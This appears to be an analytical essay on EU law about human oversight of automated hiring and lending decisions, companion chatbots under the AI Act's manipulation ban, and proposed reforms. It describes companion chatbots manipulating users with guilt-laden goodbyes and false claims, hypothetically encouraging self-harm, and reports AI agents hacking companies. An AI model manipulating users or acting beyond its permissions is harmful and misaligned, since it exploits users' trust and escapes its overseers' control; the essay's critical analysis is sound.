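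The overseers thought they were better than a machine at judging an applicant's situation and softer qualities, such as how someone came across in an interview. They wanted more information about each applicant, clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their earlier choices had turned out well.

Thirteen volunteers cannot represent two professions, but their loyalty to the employer points to a problem that a warning about automation bias would not solve. A recruiter who believes his company prefers a certain type of applicant has little reason to correct a program that favors the same type.

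Gaudeul and colleagues recommend checking the whole process instead of relying on individual reviewers. Companies would monitor decisions for bias after human review, examine the cases in which staff overrode the software, and show staff data on their own biases. Some of the 14 researchers and practitioners at a workshop proposed that the software should also challenge staff decisions, for example by flagging suspicious patterns.

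### When people follow and when they resist

Other studies have found much more deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI advice. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group in up to 90 percent of cases.

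Differences in study design probably explain much of the gap between 55 and 90 percent. The CV study matched the candidates' qualifications, so participants had few other reasons to prefer one over another. The Italian and German professionals saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, and many had firm views about which of these mattered.

The results also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether an offender would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used specialists on tasks from their own field. Three other studies that used specialists in this way found only weak signs of bias. The survey suggests that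 much of the bias in earlier experiments came from participants who had no incentive to check the advice properly. This is somewhat reassuring for employers with experienced staff, although specialists who resist bad advice may also resist good advice.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments for their Dutch study, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). People followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice in any of the three, which calls into question the idea that officials simply obey computers. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, the researchers found what they call selective adherence, meaning that people followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about a group.

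The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and did not find selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The Joint Research Centre's report cites the study as evidence that people give more weight to advice that confirms their biases, but that was the result of the second experiment, not the third.

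Later work supports part of the idea. The Joint Research Centre's report describes a 2023 study in which police officers put more trust in AI recommendations that matched their professional judgement. In the report's own experiment, advice and personal preference each influenced the choice, but neither consistently strengthened the other's effect. A German recruiter who prefers Germans and uses a program with the same preference would then be more biased than either influence alone would make him, even if he trusted the program no more than his colleagues do.

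### Where a human improves the result

Human review is most likely to help where people are at least as good at the task as the machine. Wilson and colleagues' critique of the phrase "human in the loop" cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of just over a hundred experiments. On average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two would have alone. Working together led to losses where the AI outperformed people and gains where it did not. Explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference.

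This is a problem for both laws, because a reviewer who improves a mediocre system may make an excellent one less accurate. The reviewer's value also depends on what the person and system together are compared with, since the same review found that people with AI usually did better than people without it.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a method for evaluating algorithmic advice and applies it to real cash bail decisions in an American court. Judges see an algorithm's recommendation in some cases, chosen at random, and not in others. A judge still makes every decision, so nobody's liberty depends on the software alone, but the researchers can calculate the range within which the algorithm's own performance must lie. The recommendations did not make the judges more accurate, but the judges, with or without them, generally did better than the algorithm would have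 done alone.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) asked 28 trained specialists to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their overall performance, but they abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one at a rate of 7 percent. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though with only 28 participants the study may have missed a moderate effect. When specialists did follow wrong advice, time pressure appeared to make them rely on it more heavily, so their estimates ended up further from the truth.

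Some evidence suggests that awareness of bias helps. In the CV study, some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and social status, which made them up to 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes. The Joint Research Centre's report mentions a 2021 experiment in which only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes relied less on a biased AI. Both findings give employers a reason to train overseers, as the AI Act requires, but a course taken a year ago may not have the same effect as a reminder just before the task.

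### From a short test to a working day

Apart from the bail trial, these experiments mostly used simulated decisions and short tasks. The professionals in Italy and Germany could not read a CV, telephone an applicant or ask a colleague. The researchers excluded people who took more than 30 minutes for the hiring test or 44 minutes for the lending test. Adding up numbers is also unlike most jobs, so a recruiter's experience may have been of little use.

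The Austrian employment advisers in the earlier court case had far more information, including an interview, than the experiment's participants did. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the advisers caught the model's errors, and it does not refute the Vienna court's finding that their involvement was real.

Longer use could make oversight better or worse. A recruiter may learn that the program undervalues foreign degrees and start checking for this mistake, or he may see 300 sensible rankings in a row and stop checking. Mistakes are also usually rarer at work than in a laboratory, where researchers often plant them to have something to measure. A person who finds one error among ten cases in an experiment may therefore miss one among a thousand at work.

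The experiments also measure decisions one at a time. They show little about an overseer who studies the overall results and can switch the system off, which is the kind of oversight that Baum and Laux consider most useful. A provider that expects a competent reviewer to look for faults may also build a better product in the first place, but error rates in a 12-question test would not reflect that.

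### Green's case against oversight rules

Before the EU adopted the AI Act, the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green argued that rules requiring human oversight rest on weak evidence. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restricted decisions that are "solely" automated, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others stressed that officials must keep their discretion, or demanded "meaningful" human input.

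Green found two flaws in policies that require human oversight of algorithms. First, most research suggested that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Second, if oversight does not work, permitting an algorithm on condition that a human oversees it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Agencies and software companies can then shift the blame for its mistakes to front-line staff.

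This might also happen outside government, as in the case of the bank's recruiter. When the woman who cared for her father complains, the bank can point out that a trained employee with full power to override the ranking confirmed her rejection. The software company can add that its screen had an override button. Both statements may be true, and together they make the recruiter, who has 72 seconds per application, look like the cause of the problem.

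Research since 2021 partly supports Green's first point. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not correct a system they knew to be discriminatory. But the bail trial and the studies with specialists suggest that "cannot reliably" is too sweeping. How well people oversee a machine depends on the task, their expertise and the quality of the machine.

Defenders of the AI Act can also reply that it combines human oversight with requirements that providers manage risks and check their data. This addresses the criticism that a reviewer serves as an excuse for skipping other safeguards, but not the criticism that nobody has to show that the reviewer makes a difference.

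Green does not want to abolish human review or ban algorithms. He proposes two steps before a government agency may use an algorithm for important decisions:

1. The agency explains in writing why the algorithm is suitable. It supplies evidence that the algorithm improves decisions and that the planned human oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, the agency may not use it even with oversight.
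2. The agency publishes this justification and waits for public review and approval.

Under this proposal, the Austrian employment service would have needed more than guidelines and training records. It could have used its pilot to test whether jobseekers whom an adviser moved to another group turned out to belong there. The impact assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act requires less, because a public body only has to describe its oversight measures. Public approval would make little sense for a bank's recruitment software, but a bank could still collect the evidence that the first step requires.

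Evidence about accuracy can also favor removing the human reviewer. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, following the discriminatory system without human review would have produced the best financial result. Green's proposal would still block that system because it violates fundamental rights. A human reviewer would be harder to justify if a fair system performed better alone, unless the reviewer served some purpose other than catching errors.

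### Dignity, responsibility and the chance to be heard

Many defenders of human oversight think it has other purposes. *Better together*, an article on oversight in the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside equal treatment and freedom from bias. On this view, a woman who loses a job opportunity should be able to explain her circumstances to someone who can understand them, and someone should have to answer for the result. HIIG, a Berlin institute that researches the internet and society, calls human judgement indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases.

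Green accepts some of this. He writes that justice in an individual case requires human judgement where the decision involves ethical questions or a person's particular context. But he objects that policies invoke dignity without showing that oversight protects it.

A recent experiment gives the defenders some support. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US jobseekers to make eight choices, each between two invented hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied the systems' features, including the share of qualified applicants each system wrongly rejected.

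| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the probability of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 percent | 28.5 |
| A human reviews a rejection on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
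| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body checks for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants valued an appeal about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 percent of qualified people. The same was true of the option of a human from the start and of the bias check. If applicants wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them. The test could not rule out a larger change in the value of human involvement, but the data did not support the prediction that this value rises with errors.

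Wang and colleagues conclude that people seem to value these procedures partly for their own sake. But the jobseekers were choosing between descriptions, and nobody told them how often an appeal succeeded, so some may have assumed that a human review would catch most mistakes. Even the best system in the test wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so the study cannot show what people would want from a nearly perfect one.

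Older research cited by Wang and colleagues reveals a weakness in the defenders' argument that Green could exploit. People judged a procedure fairer if they had been able to speak, even when it was too late to change the decision. A company could therefore satisfy applicants with a polite conversation that has no effect on the outcome. People's wish to be heard is a good reason to give them a hearing, but their satisfaction afterwards does not show whether anyone considered what they said.

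The law puts a person in charge partly so that someone feels answerable for the outcome, but being put in charge does not by itself make a person take responsibility. The Joint Research Centre's report describes a 2024 study which found that people do not necessarily feel guilty when they follow a biased algorithm. The explanation given is that they hold the authority that gave the instruction responsible.

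Dignity and accuracy therefore call for separate tests, since a recruiter could do well on one and badly on the other. Test applications with planted errors can measure accuracy. To find out whether oversight gives applicants a hearing, a bank would have to check whether the recruiter read what they wrote, answered their arguments and sometimes changed the result because of them.

Applicants can seldom check either. Levitina points out that people must rely on whatever human review a company provides and cannot influence its quality. She proposes telling them how much a human took part in the decision and how that person worked with the software. The woman ranked 310th, for example, would then learn whether anyone had opened her application.

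## Companion chatbots and the ban on manipulation

Companion chatbots talk to their users, often every day, and can affect how those users spend their evenings and their money. Article 22 of the GDPR gives users little help with this because it concerns decisions about people, such as rejecting an application, and a companion chatbot makes no such decision. The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation is more relevant, but the best-known European case about a companion chatbot was decided under the GDPR.

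### What the Italian authority punished

Luka, a company in San Francisco, launched the chatbot Replika in 2017. Users create a virtual companion that can act as a confidant, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Luka marketed Replika as good for users' emotional wellbeing, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). Users' conversations also feed and improve the underlying language model, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines.

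In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to suspend the service in Italy because of risks to children. On 10 April 2025 it fined the company €5 million. The EDPB's *AI*, a summary of the decision on the European Data Protection Board's website, lists failings in three areas:

- **Legal basis.** Until 2 February 2023, Luka had not identified the legal basis for processing users' data. Its privacy policy referred vaguely to contract, consent and legal authorisation without linking them to particular uses, as Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million* explains.
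- **Transparency.** The privacy policy was inadequate in several other respects.
- **Age checks.** Luka said that minors could not use Replika but, until the same date, did nothing to check anyone's age. The Garante found that the system Luka introduced later still had flaws.

The Garante also ordered Luka to comply with the GDPR. It deferred the question of which legal bases cover the AI system over its whole life cycle to a separate proceeding.

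None of these findings concerns how the chatbot influenced adults' choices or how attached they became to it. Luka could have fixed all three problems and continued the same conversations with its adult users. The GDPR requires "fair" processing, and an authority could argue that using someone's confidences to keep them talking is unfair, but the Garante made no such finding. Its decision protected users' control over their data but not their freedom from manipulation. The AI Act's ban on manipulation could not have applied, because it took effect two years after most of the conduct the Garante punished.

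### The elements of the two bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) bans the exploitation of certain vulnerabilities. An authority has to establish every element of the ban it relies on.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a): manipulation | Article 5(1)(b): exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system | Required | Required |
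| The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Required | Not required |
| The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Not required | Required |
| The objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially | Required | Required |
| The person's ability to make an informed decision is appreciably impaired, leading to a decision they would not otherwise have made | Required | Not required |
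| The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Required | Required |

The Commission interpreted these elements in its February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

A subliminal technique works below conscious awareness, for example through images shown too briefly to notice. A manipulative technique undermines free choice, typically by exploiting a psychological weakness, and a deceptive technique relies on false or misleading information. Companion chatbots are more likely to use manipulative or deceptive techniques than subliminal ones.

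The Commission does not require that anyone intended the manipulation, although the word "purposefully" suggests it. A chatbot can learn manipulative behaviour from its training data, or from a training method that rewards answers people rate highly. The Commission excludes "merely incidental" manipulation from the ban only if the provider has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

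The ban applies only if the effect on behaviour is substantial. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the affected group would respond. They may look at a particular individual instead if the manipulation is highly personalised, as it often would be with a companion that adapts to its user.

The exploitation ban protects only people with certain vulnerabilities. It covers people in extreme poverty and may cover people who are temporarily unemployed or deep in debt. It does not cover loneliness, because anyone can become lonely and loneliness is not a social or economic situation. The Commission adds that exploiting loneliness may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

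Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

### Examples on both sides of the line

The guidelines contain dozens of examples. Those in the right-hand column below are banned only if all the other elements are present too.

| Outside the bans | Potentially banned |
|---|---|
| A companion with a humanlike manner makes users more engaged, without making serious harm or unhealthy dependency likely | A companion uses emotional cues that make users dependent and encourage addiction-like use, with possible suicidal behaviour |
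| A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking | A wellbeing chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise excessively without rest or water |
| A chatbot occasionally invents facts, although its provider has warned users and added safeguards | A chatbot imitates a relative's voice to carry out a scam |
| An AI toy or game helps children learn | An AI toy rewards a child for increasingly dangerous challenges, such as handling sharp objects |

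The two companions in the first row may have been built in much the same way. They differ mainly in their effect on users, so a provider cannot rely on a design review alone and has to observe those effects over time. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the Commission cites research by Laestadius and colleagues on the mental health harms of emotional dependence on Replika, in a passage on children's attachment to humanlike AI. The evidence about attachment therefore influenced the guidelines, though it played no part in the findings against Luka.

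### A goodbye, a sale and a crisis

Suppose a 40-year-old man with a steady income uses a companion app every evening.

When a user says he is going to bed, a companion chatbot may reply that it will be miserable without him and beg him to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined replies of this kind. The researchers had a language model play human users, chat with companion apps such as Talkie, PolyBuzz and Character.ai, and then say goodbye. Two people sorted the apps' responses into six types of manipulative tactic. One type implies that leaving would hurt the chatbot emotionally, and another presses the user to answer questions.

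The reply probably counts as a manipulative or deceptive technique under Article 5(1)(a), since it uses guilt and falsely suggests that software suffers. If the user stays ten minutes longer than he meant to, it may also have distorted his behaviour, but the case fails because losing ten minutes is not significant harm.

The Commission considers the number of people affected, but it also requires a significant effect on each of them. An authority therefore cannot build a case by adding up trivial losses across users, even though a million people who each lose ten minutes in one night lose nearly 167,000 hours in total. It can add up one user's losses over time, and ten minutes every night comes to about 61 hours a year. If the app keeps him awake until 3 a.m. for months and his health breaks down, the harm element could be satisfied.

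Now suppose the app has learned from their conversations that he is lonely, and offers him a paid version for €20 a month. Article 5(1)(b) does not apply, because loneliness is not one of the listed vulnerabilities. Under Article 5(1)(a), an accurate description of the paid features is ordinary persuasion, but a false warning that his companion will forget him unless he pays is deceptive. Even a case based on the false warning would probably fail, because €240 a year is unlikely to be significant financial harm for someone with his income.

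If he were deep in debt, the authority might be able to use Article 5(1)(b). It would have to show that the app exploited his financial situation, but not that it used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, and the same €240 would do him more harm. The Commission also gives a similar example with higher stakes, in which a chatbot's advertising exploits emotional dependency to push people into seriously harmful financial decisions.

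In the third case, he writes that he is in despair, and the app encourages him to injure himself. The guidelines expressly mention chatbots that promote self-harm, so the harm element is easy to satisfy. The dispute would be about the technique. If the app had spent weeks telling him that nobody else understood him, an authority could call this manipulation. If the encouragement was a single reply that slipped past a safety filter, the provider would describe it as incidental and point to its precautions, and the app may not have broken the ban even though it contributed to the worst outcome of the three.

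A 14-year-old in the same situation would have stronger protection because the authority could rely on Article 5(1)(b). The authority would still have to show that the app exploited the child's age, but not that it used a manipulative technique or impaired the child's ability to decide.

### What the harm threshold leaves lawful

The Commission explains that the bans protect "individual autonomy and well-being", but they apply only if the person suffers significant harm, or is likely to, as well as losing autonomy. A user who chats ten minutes longer every night because of a technique he might resent if he understood it has lost some control over his time, and Article 5 permits this. Critics can fairly object that a rule meant to protect free choice allows manipulation when the harm is less serious.

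Defenders of the threshold reply that a lower one would catch advertising and legitimate advice. A charity appeal may use guilt, a running app may nag people who skip a session, and a doctor may frighten a patient into taking medicine. Under Recital 29 of the AI Act, common and legitimate commercial practices, including advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Breaches of Article 5 also carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission gives the severity of these fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly.

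This is a good argument against simply deleting the word "significant" from Article 5, but a weaker argument that manipulation below the threshold should be lawful. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, has no significant-harm requirement, and advertising has continued under it. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), Sibony, Esposito and colleagues treat continuing to use a service as such a decision under the existing interpretation of the directive.

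The plea at bedtime may therefore already break consumer law, even though it is too minor for the AI Act to ban. That makes the gap smaller than Article 5 alone suggests. But consumer law protects people only in their dealings with traders, while the AI Act's bans also cover other uses, such as a political movement using a chatbot to radicalise people.

### Proving the cause

An authority has to connect the technique to the person's behaviour and the behaviour to the harm. Both links are hard to prove for a companion app. Many people may turn to such an app because they are already lonely or depressed, so a finding that its users are unhappier than other people would not show that the app caused their unhappiness. A provider can also argue that a divorce or a lost job caused the harm, since under the guidelines it is not responsible for outside factors that it could neither control nor reasonably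 foresee.

The legal standard is lower than this difficulty suggests. It doesn't require harm to have happened already, only a plausible link between the technique and the harm and a reasonable likelihood that the harm will occur. An authority could use the farewell study's method and have simulated users say goodbye to an app a thousand times. This would show how often the app used a manipulative technique, but not how the technique affected real users.

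The best evidence would come from a randomised test in which half the users received emotional pleas and half received a simple goodbye. After several months, researchers could compare how long the two groups spent on the app and how well they slept. A provider can run this test far more easily than a regulator, but has little reason to look for harm and publish the result. Deliberately exposing people to pleas that might harm them would also be ethically problematic.

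Gradual influence is even harder to judge. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her and promises to always be there. Each message looks harmless, but over several months the child may come to rely on the app instead of on other people. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up over time, but an authority would still have to decide when comfort became manipulation.

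The guidelines distinguish manipulation from persuasion mainly by openness and benefit. Manipulation is usually covert and serves the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion is transparent and lets people judge for themselves. A companion app can fit both descriptions. Its users know that they are talking to software and enjoy its affection, but the provider earns more the longer they stay. The Commission also gives weight to consent, but a user who agreed to emotional conversation on the first day did not know how dependent he would be after six months. His agreement may therefore be weak evidence of what he would freely choose.

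### Knowing that it is a machine

Under Article 50, people must be made aware that they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious. This helps against impersonation, because a man who knows that the voice on the phone is synthetic is less likely to send money to a caller claiming to be his nephew.

The disclosure duty does much less for someone who chose an artificial companion. Replika's users sign up for a virtual friend, so they learn nothing new from a notice that the friend is virtual. Recital 29 recognises that people may be unable to resist an attempt to influence them even when they are aware of it. The Commission accordingly treats disclosure as a way to reduce the risk of deception, and leaves open whether a chatbot could break the ban even if its provider discloses that it is artificial.

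Disclosure may even help a provider in a dispute. Because the guidelines associate persuasion with transparency, the provider can argue that its users knew what they were dealing with. An authority should answer that users who know they are talking to a machine may still not know that its goodbye messages are meant to prolong the conversation. Article 50 does not require anyone to disclose that purpose.

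### Enforcement so far

Enforcement is only beginning, nearly two years after the bans took effect. Member states had to designate their supervisory authorities by August 2025, and some were late. The Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

Denmark's digital agency announced in September 2026 that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, which included the telemarketing industry (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). No authority appears to have fined the maker of a companion chatbot under Article 5 yet. The most prominent reported investigation under the Act concerns hacking, not emotional manipulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's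 AI Office is looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies.

It is too early to call the bans a failure, because providers may have made changes to avoid fines that outsiders would not see in their products. But without decisions or judgments, providers have only non-binding examples to guide them on how much emotional pressure is too much.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

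On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which could cover much of what falls below the AI Act's threshold. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a directly applicable regulation and add new rules on manipulative and addictive design. Parliament and Council have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final law entered into force.

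Article 10 would prohibit any trader from designing or operating an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the similar rule in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms and exempts practices that fall under existing consumer or data protection law. Article 10 would not require significant harm. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover for certain infringements across several member states.

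The proposal states expressly that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, which would make the companion app's bedtime plea easier to challenge. It also widens the definition of vulnerable consumers to include people affected by a "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Someone who has just lost his wife might qualify, but ordinary loneliness probably would not be enough. A court would also have to decide whether the sentences a chatbot generates are part of the "interface".

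The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the package could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer losses a year, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. This figure includes the value of lost time, so here the Commission does count small losses across many people. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the association European Digital Rights, welcomes the proposal but thinks it leaves too much of the work to users. The technology industry association CCIA, by contrast, considers much of the proposal redundant in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026). Apple, Google and TikTok had argued during the consultation that existing law already dealt with these harms, as Goutbeek (2025) reported in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*.

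The companies may be right that existing consumer law already prohibits the bedtime plea, but a general clause that nobody has yet applied to a chatbot gives users less certainty than a specific rule. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the term "addictive design" had never appeared in the operative part of an EU legislative text before this proposal and the KIDS Act, which was proposed the same autumn.

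The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, deals with companion chatbots directly, but only where minors can use them. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not reuse what a child had told it in earlier conversations, except where necessary for safety. Roeingh explains that the exception is necessary because the memory that deepens a child's attachment may also allow the system to recognise that she mentioned suicide the night before. He doubts that providers can predict when attachment will turn into dependency, especially since the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The proposal would give an adult user of Replika no equivalent protection.

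## The Digital Omnibus: proposed changes to automated decisions and AI training

In autumn 2026, while the European Commission was proposing stricter rules on manipulative design, the EU was still negotiating an earlier Commission proposal to relax parts of the GDPR. The Commission published it on 19 November 2025 as COM(2025) 837, the companion to the AI Act amendment that the EU adopted in July 2026. Two of the proposed changes would directly affect people's control. One would make it easier for companies to let software make decisions about their customers. The other would state in the GDPR that companies may develop and run AI with personal data based on their legitimate interests, without asking for consent.

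The proposal becomes law only if Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on the same text. National ambassadors agreed on the Council's negotiating mandate, document 14756/26, on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

### Three versions of Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR currently grants a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The CJEU treats this right as a prohibition with exceptions for contract, statute and explicit consent. The Commission's proposal would reword it as a permission, so that a decision "may" rest solely on automated processing, but only if it meets one of the same three conditions.

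The new wording changes little logically, just as a sign reading "No entry except for residents" keeps out the same cars as one reading "Only residents may enter". But the wording could matter in a doubtful case, because courts usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. Under the Commission's version, a company could argue that contract, statute and consent are now ordinary conditions rather than exceptions.

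The Commission's change to the contract condition is more important. An automated decision would still have to be "necessary" for a contract, but it could meet that test "regardless of whether" the company could make the decision by other means. According to a recital, a company may automate a decision even if a human could make it, but should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. The Commission did not change the conditions on statute and consent, the restrictions on sensitive data, or the existing safeguards, including human review on request.

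The member states' first compromise in the Council of the EU appeared to drop the new structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. The Council's draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the "right not to be subject". It also contains a recital saying that the possibility of a human making a decision does not rule out automating it.

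Even in the preamble, the Commission's idea could influence judges, as recital 71 of the GDPR influenced them in the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings. Member states kept revising the package until October, so the mandate's wording on Article 22 may differ from the May draft.

### An online lender with staff to spare

Suppose an online lender offers loans of up to €2,000. It has enough loan officers to decide every application within a day, but it prefers software that decides in a minute. The software refuses 1,000 people a week.

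Under current law, the lender probably cannot rely on the contract exception. The CJEU has not interpreted "necessary" in Article 22. But in a 2023 case about Meta's advertising, it held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable and there is no workable, less intrusive alternative. Here the lender has an alternative, because it already employs people who could make the decision. Its promise of a decision within a minute helps its case only if customers need the money that quickly. Otherwise the lender needs a statute that permits the automated decision, or explicit consent from applicants who could choose to have an employee decide instead.

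Under the Commission's text, the lender may automate all its decisions, even if loan officers are available to make them. Each rejected applicant can still ask for a person to review the case. If 50 of them do, the officers look at 50 files a week instead of 1,000. Some of the other 950 will have accepted a correct refusal. Others won't have known that they could object, or will have gone to another lender.

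The lender would probably also succeed under the May draft, but this is less certain. A recital cannot override an article, but "necessary" is vague enough that a judge could use the recital to interpret it. A rejected applicant could respond that the member states declined to put the Commission's words in the article itself.

| Text | Basic rule | Effect of having staff who could decide | Result for the lender |
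|---|---|---|---|
| Law in force | Right not to be subject to the decision, which the CJEU reads as a prohibition | Counts against necessity | Probably needs a statute or freely given consent |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | The decision "may" be automated under one of three conditions | None, according to the article | Allowed, with human review on request |
| Council draft, May 2026 | Right not to be subject to the decision | Does not rule out automation, according to a recital | Probably allowed, but open to challenge |

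The lender would get the same result under the October mandate if that text keeps both the right and the recital.

The change would matter more outside lending, because borrowers can also ask for human review under the Consumer Credit Directive. The bank that rejected 360 job applicants based on a program's ranking could argue that it had to choose somebody in order to conclude an employment contract, and that it was free to automate that choice. The woman ranked 310th would then have to ask for a human to read her application. The Commission's wording still leaves open whether a credit agency such as SCHUFA can rely on a contract between the borrower and the bank.

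### Legal certainty and weaker safeguards

The Commission presents the reform as clarification. According to recitals in the May draft, the changes are meant to stimulate innovation and cut compliance costs while "preserving the same level of data protection". The argument for clarifying Article 22 has merit. A human can make almost any decision if the company is willing to wait and pay. If that possibility were enough to make automation unnecessary, the contract exception would cover hardly anything. Lenders cannot tell today how much delay or expense a court would expect them to accept.

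The claim that protection stays the same is less convincing. A company that currently needs consent must offer a real alternative before the decision, but under the Commission's text it could wait for people to complain afterwards. The legislators could also have clarified the law without going this far, for example by allowing automation where human review would take too long for the service the customer ordered.

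In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi called Article 22 "one of the GDPR’s key safeguards against harmful automated decision-making" and welcomed the first Council draft's removal of the Commission's change. However, the recital in the later May draft would give companies much of what the Commission had offered them. The business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, called the Council's retreat from simplification a step in entirely the wrong direction.

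In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the Digital Omnibus. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that they examined whether the proposal would simplify compliance, improve legal certainty and protect fundamental rights, and had serious concerns about some of the GDPR changes.

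They called for deleting Article 41a, which would have let the Commission help define when pseudonymised data, in which a company has replaced names with codes, no longer count as personal. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary in favour of the reform, criticised member states for following this advice. It argued that another body should interpret "personal data" because the EDPB resists any meaningful limit on the term.

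It is fair to worry about any regulator that defines its own field. But the Commission would be an awkward replacement, because it is also responsible for the EU's competitiveness programme. The authorities are at least independent of the Commission, and the courts can correct them.

### Meta's opt-out and the Cologne ruling

Training an AI model on someone's posts doesn't involve a decision about that person, so no version of Article 22 applies. The company still needs a legal basis for using the data.

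In April 2025 Meta announced it would train its AI models on public posts and comments by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, and on people's conversations with its chatbot. It said it would leave out private messages between friends and family. Users received a notice in the app or by email with a link to an objection form, which did not require a reason. Meta planned to start on 27 May 2025 and relied on its legitimate interests instead of asking for consent.

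The number of people whose posts Meta can use depends largely on the default for users who do nothing. Suppose 10 of every 100 users would fill in a form, whether it was an objection or a consent form. Meta could use the posts of the other 90 if objection were required, but of only those 10 if consent were required. Users who ignore the notice may not mind, or may not have understood it, and Meta cannot tell which.

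A consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May 2025 (case 15 UKl 2/25), after the quick examination usual in urgent proceedings. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI and could not achieve this equally well by less intrusive means. In weighing that interest against the users' rights, the judges considered that Meta would use only posts that were already public, had informed its users and would remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. Users could also keep their data out by objecting or making their posts private.

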